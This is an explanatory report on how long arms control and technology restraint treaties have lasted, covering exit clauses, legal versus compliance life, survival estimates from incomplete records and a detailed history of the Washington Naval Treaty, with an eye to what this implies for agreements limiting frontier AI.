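# How long arms control and technology restraint treaties have lasted, and what that suggests for AI agreements

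## Restraint treaties and the ways to measure how long they last

A restraint treaty is a binding agreement in which states give up or limit a weapon, technology or activity they could otherwise pursue. Examples include the naval limits of the 1920s, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Some restraint treaties ended within about fifteen years, while others are still in force after more than fifty.

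Restraint treaties overlap with arms control but are not the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements for members of the US Congress, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This definition includes informal guidelines and restraints that one government adopts alone, which are not restraint treaties because they are not legally binding. The Montreal Protocol is a restraint treaty but not arms control, because it has nothing to do with weapons.

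How long these treaties last matters to people who hope governments could agree to hold back dangerous AI, because such an agreement would protect people only while it lasted. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals of this kind treat the limits as temporary, but that little attention has gone to how they would end. An agreement might end because it has achieved its purpose or because a signatory wants to leave before then, and only the second is a failure. A treaty's lifespan therefore means little unless we compare it with the time needed. A twelve-year limit is long enough if researchers need ten years to make advanced AI safe, but far too short if they need thirty.

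### Six treaties and their dates

Most of the detailed evidence on how long restraint lasts comes from six treaties. The table shows each treaty's years in force, counted from the date it began to bind its parties until it ended or, if it is still in force, until December 2026.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | Entry into force | End date | Years in force | What the parties gave up or limited |
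|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | 31 December 1936 | 13.4 | Tonnage of warships and calibre of their guns |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1 December 1959 | 23 June 1961 | In force | 65.5 so far | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapon tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | In force | 51.7 so far | Development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons |
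| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29.7 | Nationwide defences against ballistic missiles |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | In force | 37.9 so far | Substances that deplete the ozone layer |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | 31.2 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |

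The dates for the Antarctic Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the two missile treaties come from *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2021), an annex to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), and the State Department's *Limitation of anti-ballistic missile systems* (1973), the American edition of the ABM text, agree with SIPRI where they overlap. The Montreal Protocol dates come from the depositary's official record, the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*.

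The source for the Washington treaty is the UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*. Such records are worth checking because Finke says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, while the British record dates the notice to 29 December 1934, a little over eleven years after the treaty took effect.

The three surviving treaties show no sign of losing members. The Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties in May 2025, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty*. The BWC has 189 parties, and none has used its right to withdraw. The Montreal Protocol has 198, and the Dutch government's party-by-party record, Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, lists no renunciations.

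Signature is a poor starting point for measuring how long a treaty lasts, because months or years can pass before the treaty binds anyone. The ABM Treaty took a little over four months to enter into force and the BWC almost three years. The Antarctic Treaty could not enter into force until all twelve signatories had ratified it. According to the dates in Overheid.nl's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the last three, Argentina, Australia and Chile, ratified on 23 June 1961. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990.

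START II, a 1993 agreement between Russia and the United States to cut nuclear warheads, never entered into force. Both countries ratified it but never exchanged the ratification documents. Agreements like this have no lifespan to measure, so they are left out of the table and any average based on it. Anyone forecasting from the day of signature has to allow separately for the chance that the treaty never takes effect.

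### How treaties end

The simplest way for a treaty to end is to expire on a date set in its own text. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, entered into force on 5 December 1994 and expired fifteen years later, on 5 December 2009.

Withdrawal is one party's decision to leave a treaty, usually after a period of notice. The United States told Russia on 13 December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. Whether a treaty survives a withdrawal depends largely on who remains. When the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia's foreign ministry declared that the treaty had ceased to have effect (The Pioneer, *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States*, 2019). The treaty had little purpose with only one of the two main missile powers in it. By contrast, North Korea announced its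 immediate withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and that treaty is still in force for everyone else. The other parties dispute whether North Korea has left.

The end of the Washington Naval Treaty was partly an expiry and partly a withdrawal. Under Article XXIII (in the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the text), the treaty was to run until 31 December 1936, and any power that wanted it to end then had to give at least two years' notice. Japan gave notice two days before the deadline, and the treaty ended for all the powers.

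A state can also suspend a treaty, which means it stops carrying out its obligations without leaving. Russia did this in February 2023 with New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty remained legally in force until it expired. The INF Treaty ended sooner after its suspension, because both countries suspended their obligations in 2019 during the six-month notice period for American withdrawal.

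Replaced treaties are harder to classify. New START replaced a 2002 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons and continued to limit the same weapons. A count of treaties would record an ending there, even though the United States and Russia still accepted limits. Treaties are easier to count, but whether the limits continue matters more to the people they protect.

Finally, states can let an agreement fall into disuse without formally ending it. The Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military information, shows how this can begin. Its participants are supposed to update it every five years, but SIPRI notes that the reissue due in 2016 did not occur. SIPRI still listed the arrangement in 2021. Disuse has no official date, so counts based on treaty records will tend to miss it.

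### Legal life and compliance life

A treaty can remain in force after a party has stopped obeying it, so its lifespan can be measured in two ways. **Legal life** runs from entry into force until the treaty expires or is terminated. **Compliance life** runs from entry into force until the first serious breach by a major party.

The INF Treaty had a legal life of 31 years. In its withdrawal statement, available in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the US government traced Russia's work on a forbidden cruise missile back to at least the mid-2000s. If the breach began around 2005, the compliance life was about 17 years, a little over half the legal life. But that date is open to argument. The US has made the accusation publicly since 2014, according to the think tank CSIS, and Russia denies the breach.

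Compliance life is closer than legal life to what people want from a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of arms control argue that without strict enforcement an agreement can become lopsided, with the United States keeping the rules while others break them. A long legal life does not answer that objection, because a treaty can remain in force while some parties violate it.

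Compliance life is also much harder to measure, because a breach may stay secret for years. Boris Yeltsin, for example, admitted as president of Russia that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). If a treaty has no known breach, its recorded compliance life is therefore a maximum, since a later disclosure could shorten it.

Measuring compliance life also requires deciding which breaches are serious. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, parties owed a report on their emission targets by February 2025. By September, Finke notes, only 57 of 194 had submitted one. If late paperwork counted as a serious breach, few large agreements would have a compliance life of any real length. Two people looking up the legal life of the same treaty, by contrast, will nearly always get the same answer.

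### Estimating lifespans from an unfinished record

Three of the six treaties have not ended, so even with exact dates, nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call this **right-censoring**, which means that the final lifespan is unknown but is at least as long as the present age. For the Antarctic Treaty, we know only that its legal life will exceed 65 years. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial closes and some of the patients are still alive.

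Suppose, for example, that there have been six treaties. Four ended, after 4, 6, 8 and 12 years, and the other two are still in force after 30 and 40 years.

The four treaties that ended lasted an average of 7.5 years. This figure is too low as an estimate of how long treaties last, because it leaves out the two that are still in force, whose average age is 35 years. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that treaties hardly ever end, which is too optimistic because it leaves out the four that failed early. Averaging all six ages does not fix the problem either, because it treats the surviving treaties as if they were going to end today.

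The **hazard rate** gets round this by using both groups. It is the probability per year that a treaty still in force will end. The simplest estimate divides the number of endings by the total number of years that all the treaties have spent in force:

4 endings ÷ (4 + 6 + 8 + 12 + 30 + 40) years = 4 ÷ 100 = 4% per year

The treaties still in force add 70 years to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so the estimate includes their long records without requiring a guess about when they will end. If the rate stays constant, the average lifespan is 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 years. The chance that a treaty lasts *n* years is 0.96ⁿ, or about 66% for ten years and 50% for seventeen. Only about 36% of such treaties would reach the 25-year average, because a few that last very long raise it.

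The constant rate is an assumption that treaty texts give some reason to doubt. START I had a fifteen-year term, so its risk of ending by expiry was zero until the term ran out and then jumped. The sample is also small. Three of the six treaties in the table have ended, so one more ending would raise the numerator by a third.

The result also depends on which treaties are counted. A **reference class** is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurs within that set. Base rates vary widely within SIPRI's list. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I, three of the American–Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defence, ended after roughly 30, 31 and 15 years. Four treaties open to every state, on nuclear tests above ground or under water, weapons in space, weapons on the seabed and biological weapons, were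 all in force in January 2021, when the youngest had lasted 45 years.

An agreement between two rival powers looks more like the missile treaties, and one that any state can join looks more like the other four, though the cases differ in more than the number of parties. SIPRI's annex also includes the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. They have lasted a long time, so adding them would lower the apparent hazard rate, but they don't require states to give up a technology.

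## What treaty texts say about duration and exit

A treaty's closing articles partly determine how long it lasts. They set its term, when a party may leave, how much notice the party must give and whether it must give reasons. The table compares these provisions for the six treaties and for New START, which was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026.

| Treaty and article | Duration in the text | Notice before exit | Reasons required | Years in force |
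|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, XXIII | To 31 December 1936, then open-ended | Two years | No | 13.4 |
| Antarctic Treaty, XII | No end date | Two years, and only after an amendment has stalled | No | 65.5 so far |
| BWC, XIII | Unlimited | Three months | Yes | 51.7 so far |
| ABM Treaty, XV | Unlimited | Six months | Yes | 29.7 |
| Montreal Protocol, 19 | No end date | One year, after four years of obligations | No | 37.9 so far |
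| INF Treaty, XV | Unlimited | Six months | Yes | 31.2 |
| New START, XIV | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months | Yes | 15.0 |

### Treaties with an end date

The Washington Naval Treaty would have continued past the end of 1936 if no power had given notice to terminate it by the end of 1934. It would then have remained in force until two years after one of them gave notice. A power giving notice did not have to explain why, but all five powers had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

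The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) also let the powers loosen the limits without ending them. A power could call a conference if it believed that changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The United States had to convene another after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting stopped if it judged that the war affected its naval defence.

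Article XIV of New START, reproduced in NTI's *New START Treaty*, set a ten-year term that could be extended only by agreement, and by no more than five years. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the two governments agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

A treaty's parts can also have different durations. The 1930 London Naval Treaty, which added limits on smaller warships, was to end in 1936 along with the Washington treaty, except for Part IV. That part, which set rules for submarine warfare, was to continue "without limit of time", according to the National Library of New Zealand's copy.

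### Supreme interests clauses

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the BWC and New START contain almost identical supreme interests clauses. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must state what those events are.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM) and the INF Treaty require six months' notice of withdrawal. The BWC requires three months' notice to every other party and the UN Security Council, according to the copy in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972). New START would have ended three months after one side received the other's notice.

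Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties*, a review of the law on leaving treaties, that most exit clauses require no justification. Arms control treaties are among the few that require one, but they generally let the leaving state decide whether events are serious enough to justify leaving. The United States cited other countries' missile programmes when it left the ABM Treaty, and Russian violations when it left the INF Treaty.

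A state can announce its grounds for withdrawing in advance. After the New START negotiations, Russia declared that a threatening build-up of American missile defences would count as an extraordinary event, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of what makes arms control last. The clause requires a government to explain its withdrawal, but none of the four treaties lets a court reject the explanation.

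"Unlimited duration" means only that the text contains no end date. Christol (2002) points out in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* that the article that made the ABM Treaty unlimited also let either party leave it. A treaty of unlimited duration can also contain provisions that expire. The INF ban on missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect missile bases and monitor a missile factory lasted thirteen years, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Those inspections stopped in 2001, eighteen years before the treaty ended.

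### Exit from the Antarctic Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

The Antarctic Treaty is the hardest of the seven to leave. Its preamble, in the Umweltbundesamt's *Text of the Antarctic Treaty*, states the aim of keeping the continent peaceful "for ever". The treaty has no general right of withdrawal, and Article XII provides only two ways to leave, both of which depend on an amendment.

The Antarctic Treaty provides two routes to withdrawal. Under the first, a party is automatically treated as having withdrawn if it has not ratified an amendment within two years of the amendment entering into force. The second begins with a review conference, which any party with decision-making rights could request once the treaty had been in force for thirty years (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975), a point reached in June 1991. If the conference approves an amendment that does not enter into force within two years,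 any party may give notice and leave two years after that. A government using this route would need a majority at the conference and then at least four years to leave.

The 1991 Madrid Protocol, which bans mining in Antarctica, sets a longer wait of fifty years before parties can request a review conference under Article 25, according to the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*.

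Leaving the Montreal Protocol is much simpler. Under the current exit rule, in UNEP's *Article 19*, a party may give one year's notice, without stating a reason, once it has spent four years under the protocol's first set of limits. An earlier version took the same periods from the protocol's parent agreement, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, with a separate starting point for developing countries. The four years ended long ago for nearly every party, so almost any government could now leave on a year's notice.

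None of these provisions specifies when a treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed eight agreements, including the Washington, ABM, biological weapons and ozone treaties, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The provisions mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before that point.

### When the text has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for ending or leaving treaties. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows a state to withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice.

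These exceptions are vague because the drafters disagreed. Helfer traces the disagreement to two reports for the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that a treaty without an exit clause should normally last until all its parties agreed to end it. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type. In his 1963 draft, states could leave alliances and trade treaties, but disarmament treaties and treaties creating a special regime for a territory would continue indefinitely. The commission and the convention's drafters disagreed about his list, and Article 56 was the compromise.

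A restraint treaty with no exit clause would therefore be hard to leave lawfully, although a government could still argue that the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. In 1997, for example, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party consented. Denmark refused, and North Korea submitted its next report under the treaty in 2000. But other states have left treaties that gave them no express right to leave, or have left without giving the year's notice that Article 56 requires. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 56 binds states that never joined the Vienna Convention.

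Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have yet to perform. This is much stricter than a supreme interests clause, which lets the leaving state decide whether its reasons are sufficient. A state worried about a rival's new weapons would also have trouble relying on Article 62, because arms control negotiators usually foresee that possibility.

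### How common exit clauses are

Most treaties let their parties leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. Seventy percent had a withdrawal clause. Nineteen percent had an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily set aside some obligations without leaving, as the Washington treaty's wartime provision did. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

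*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of 142 randomly chosen agreements, while an older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found them in nearly 90%. Helfer warns that the 2010 results may have been influenced by the sample being mostly bilateral. In the same sample, almost all the human rights agreements had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The seven treaties here all provide some way out, so they are not typical of security agreements.

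The most common notice periods are six and twelve months. Finke calculates that a four-month period would fall at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data. By that standard, three months' notice (the BWC and New START) is short, six months' (the ABM and INF treaties) is ordinary, and two years' (the Washington treaty) is long.

In an earlier random sample of 146 agreements by Koremenos, which Helfer also reports, two-thirds had a finite duration. The share ranged from 44% of human rights agreements to nearly 80% of economic agreements.

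### The dispute over easy exit

Researchers disagree about whether exit clauses make an agreement stronger or weaker. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a right to leave works as insurance. A government is more willing to join if it knows it can get out when other members leave or conditions change. By the same reasoning, a state takes less risk in accepting a severe restriction if it can withdraw later. The INF Treaty fits this argument, because both sides gave up a whole class of missiles while keeping the right to withdraw on six months' notice. But the treaty also had unusually intrusive inspections, so the exit clause may not be the reason they accepted such a severe limit.

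The objection to withdrawal clauses is that a promise is worth less if the other side can drop it. A state may be reluctant to destroy weapons that would take years to replace when its rival could be free of the treaty in three months. It may also worry that the rival will make all the preparations the treaty allows and then leave.

Notice periods are meant to reduce this danger. A state that has given notice must obey the treaty until the period ends, and Helfer points out that it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before then. This discourages a state from leaving in order to break the rules immediately. Koremenos similarly argues that details such as the length of notice prevent opportunism and help keep cooperation stable, disagreeing with the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who regards exit provisions as softening an agreement.

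The protection that notice gives depends on how quickly a state can produce the weapon. A naval power that obeyed the Washington treaty could not start an oversized battleship until its two years' notice had run out. The treaty's replacement rules allowed three years to build a battleship, so the other powers would have had about five years' warning. The BWC's three months' notice gives far less warning, because a state could grow a stock of a biological agent much faster than it could build a fleet.

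*The Irreversibility Paradox* describes a dilemma for negotiators, whose governments want the other side's restraint to last but want to be able to reverse their own if the world becomes more dangerous. The study compares six agreements: the BWC, the INF Treaty, New START, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a US–Russian agreement to dispose of plutonium, and the unilateral pledges by Washington and Moscow in 1991 to cut short-range nuclear weapons. It concludes, "somewhat unexpectedly", that the more flexible agreements were more resilient.

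The six cases only weakly support that conclusion. According to the study, only the BWC was still in force and working relatively well in 2023. The BWC and the INF Treaty have the same supreme interests clause, so the clause cannot explain why only one survived. New START had both the clause and an end date, which made it more flexible than the INF Treaty, yet it lasted half as long. The agreements also differ in membership, legal force and subject matter. The study calls itself a "first cut" and suggests that later research hold the parties and the type of limit constant.

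It also quotes Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons specialist, who argues instead that restraint on producing plutonium has lasted because neither side needs more. If he is right, exit terms matter less than whether any party wants to leave.

### Exit terms and survival

Neither unlimited duration nor a long notice period for withdrawal predicted survival among the seven treaties. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the BWC were all concluded for unlimited duration, but the first two ended after about thirty years, while the BWC has lasted more than fifty. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and lasted the shortest time, whereas the BWC requires three months and has lost no members. No party has left the Montreal Protocol, although parties can withdraw without giving a reason.

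End dates seem to matter more. The Washington treaty and New START, the only two treaties with end dates, lasted 13.4 and 15 years, less than any of the others. But governments that distrust each other may insist on an end date, so distrust could explain both the end date and the short duration.

The treaties that have ended differ most clearly from those still in force in that one state's exit could end them for everyone. This is true of any treaty with only two parties, and under Article XXIII one state's exit also ended the naval treaty for all five powers. A state that leaves the Antarctic Treaty, the BWC or the Montreal Protocol frees only itself, and all three are still in force. With seven cases, however, the subject matter could equally explain the pattern, since each of the four treaties that ended had limited weapons central to a rivalry between major powers.

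## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building large battle fleets that they could hardly afford. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) reports that naval spending took 32% of Japan's national budget for the year to June 1922, 12% of America's and 9% of Britain's. President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington. His Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it on 12 November 1921 by listing the ships each country should scrap. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), he offered to scrap 30 finished and unfinished American ships, totalling 846,000 tons, if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000.

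### The bargain of 1922

The treaty mainly limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the most powerful warships of the time. It set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, the British Empire and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. The figures below come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Power | Capital ship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) | Capital ships kept at the start |
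|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The capital ship limits applied as each power replaced its old ships, so the American and British fleets did not become equal at once. Britain started with 580,450 tons and the United States with 500,650.

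No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed not to start building any for ten years from Hughes's speech, except for two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927. After that, a new ship could replace an old one only once the old one reached twenty years.

The three largest powers had six months from the treaty taking effect to strip their surplus ships of guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. According to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons in the final deal, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

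Japan objected to the ratio. Its naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength and doubted they could win a battle in the Pacific with 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% in return for a freeze on Pacific bases, according to historian Roger Dingman's account for the U.S. Naval Institute. Article XIX barred the United States from adding to its fortifications or naval facilities in the Philippines and Guam, Britain from doing so in Hong Kong, and Japan from doing so in Formosa and several other island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

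An American fleet crossing the Pacific would therefore have had no strong base near Japan, while Japan's smaller fleet would have struggled to attack the American coast. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty's aim as leaving each power enough ships to defend itself but too few to attack with confidence.

American shipbuilding capacity gave Japan another reason to accept. When Katō asked senior naval officials in Tokyo for advice, they replied that if the conference failed, competition in shipbuilding would be "far keener than at present", and Japan could not win it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, concludes that a country's capacity to build ships mattered as much in the negotiations as the ships it already had.

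Britain and Japan also ended their alliance, and nine countries signed a separate treaty promising to respect China's territory. The naval treaty had no inspections. Each power only had to tell the others when it started and finished building a replacement ship, and how large the ship was.

### The move to cruisers and aircraft carriers

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Cruisers were smaller, faster warships that scouted for the main fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Fanning attributes the lack of a limit on their number to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would use against them. The powers agreed only that no warship other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches.

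Navies soon built cruisers up to that ceiling. Earlier cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, concluded that the conference had ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of the cruiser. The historian Sadao Asada found that Japan led the way in designing heavy cruisers and intended them as substitutes for the battleships it could not build.

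The treaty only partly explains the larger cruisers, because American officers had wanted 10,000-ton ships before the conference. During the war they had admired Britain's *Hawkins* class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. In 1920 the navy's senior advisory board received a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. The treaty then gave the navy more reasons to want them. The navy could not build new battleships, and without more Pacific bases it needed ships that could travel far without refuelling.

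The treaty also let each power convert into aircraft carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States completed *Lexington* and *Saratoga* this way, and Japan completed *Akagi* and *Kaga*. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) points out that the powers had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had hardly used their carrier allowances. The limits therefore encouraged navies to develop carriers, which became the most important type of warship in the Second World War.

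### Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, but France and Italy refused to take part. The Americans proposed a limit of about 250,000 tons of cruisers, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site. The British wanted 70 cruisers to protect the empire's trade, which would have required at least twice the tonnage the Americans proposed, even if many of the ships were small. Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted in Washington. The talks failed, and the United States responded with its largest naval construction bill in a decade.

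When the powers met again in London in January 1930, the Depression had given them a stronger reason to save money. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald led the British delegation, and the British and American governments had already outlined a compromise on cruisers. The new treaty extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the ships the earlier treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929. The three largest powers also agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service, but they could keep three of these for training.

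The London treaty closed the cruiser gap for the United States, Britain and Japan by setting limits for each type of smaller warship. The table gives these limits in tons, taken from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Type of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
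| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan got almost exactly the 70% of American tonnage it wanted overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. As a concession, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 72% of American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, falling to 60% once the United States completed the last one in 1938. Japan's position would therefore get worse soon after the treaty came up for renewal.

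France and Italy did not accept these limits on smaller ships. To protect the other three, Article 21 allowed any of them to exceed its limits if it believed that shipbuilding by an outside power had materially affected its national security. The other two could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

At London, the powers extended limits to weapons they had left out at Washington, but doing so reopened the argument over the ratio. In Tokyo, Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, insisted on 70% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that rejecting the compromise would start an arms race Japan could not win. He needed Emperor Hirohito's support to get the treaty accepted, and then had to fight for approval from the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers. Six weeks after he won that approval, a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds.

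### Breaches of the tonnage limits

The powers scrapped their surplus ships as the treaty required, according to the U.S. Naval Institute account. Breaches mostly involved new ships heavier than the limits allowed. Somogyi and Blanton list Italy's *Trento* and *Zara* cruisers and *Littorio* battleships, and the French battleships *Richelieu* and *Jean Bart*, which France built in response to the *Littorio* class. Naval Gazing (2018) describes Japan's *Mogami* cruisers as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

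These breaches were hard to prove. The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and supplies aboard but without fuel or spare water for its boilers. No ship went to sea in that condition, so a foreign observer could not measure it directly. Fanning says that intelligence services could track the size and number of battleships, but that the many types of smaller ship were much harder to monitor. By 1933 American and British delegates at another conference in Geneva were suspicious enough of Japan to discuss checks on compliance, but they could not agree on how to punish a violator.

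The treaty's compliance life depends on which of these ships count as a serious breach. If overweight cruisers count, it lasted about a year and a half, from when the treaty took effect until Italy started building the *Trento* class in 1925. If only battleships count, it lasted about eleven years, until Italy started the *Littorio* class in 1934. The later date seems more reasonable, because the treaty was chiefly meant to limit battleships and an overweight Italian cruiser did little to change the balance between the three largest navies.

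### Japan's notice and the race that followed

Japanese opposition to the ratio began at the Washington conference. On the day Japan accepted 60%, Katō Kanji declared that war with America had started. Katō Tomosaburō, who supported the Washington treaty, became prime minister but died in 1923, leaving the navy split between supporters and opponents of the limits. Katō Kanji failed to stop the London treaty in 1930, but over the next few years his faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions.

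Japan's relations with the other powers also worsened. It invaded Manchuria in 1931 and later left the League of Nations. It then demanded a "common upper limit", which would have let it build a navy as large as Britain's or America's. Britain and the United States refused. Japan asked the other powers to join it in ending the Washington treaty, and when none agreed, it gave notice alone on 29 December 1934.

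Japan's ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system and had no plans for "naval aggrandisement". In reply, U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that Japan had a right to leave, but argued that countries needed equal security, which did not require equal navies. The United States and Britain had coasts or colonies to defend in more than one ocean, so equal fleets would have given Japan an advantage close to home.

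The treaty's notice rule kept it in force for another two years, but the powers did not use the time to save it. Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. President Franklin Roosevelt had sent an admiral and a diplomat to the talks instead of cabinet members, and in 1934 he had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships.

The economic argument for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s, political leaders expected cuts in arms spending to help the economy, but by the mid-1930s they saw that building warships created jobs. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 without Japan. According to the National Library of New Zealand copy, it kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships, lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, and included a provision in case another Washington power failed to join.

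After the Washington and London limits expired on 31 December 1936, Japan built the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships in the world, and started two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938. In 1938 Congress approved another carrier, *Hornet*, and the US Navy accelerated the design of the larger *Essex* class.

### Savings and readiness for war

Historians now generally agree that the naval treaties reduced military spending and improved relations between the powers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute account. Costlow argues that governments would have spent less anyway, and that the treaty only recorded decisions they had already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan on the assumption of no major war for ten years, and Katō Tomosaburō admitted privately that Japan had no chance of completing its planned fleet.

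But the Japanese officials who advised Katō to accept the ratio expected a faster naval race without a treaty, and the United States did increase its shipbuilding after the Geneva talks failed. Money was short in all three countries, so they might not have finished every ship they had planned. The treaty probably still prevented a good deal of construction, especially in the United States, which could best afford it.

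The main criticism is that the treaty left America and Britain unprepared for war with Japan. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, blamed it for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Article XIX did prevent the United States from strengthening its bases there until the end of 1936. Fanning doubts that this made much difference, because Hughes and Harding probably knew that Americans would never pay to defend the Philippines.

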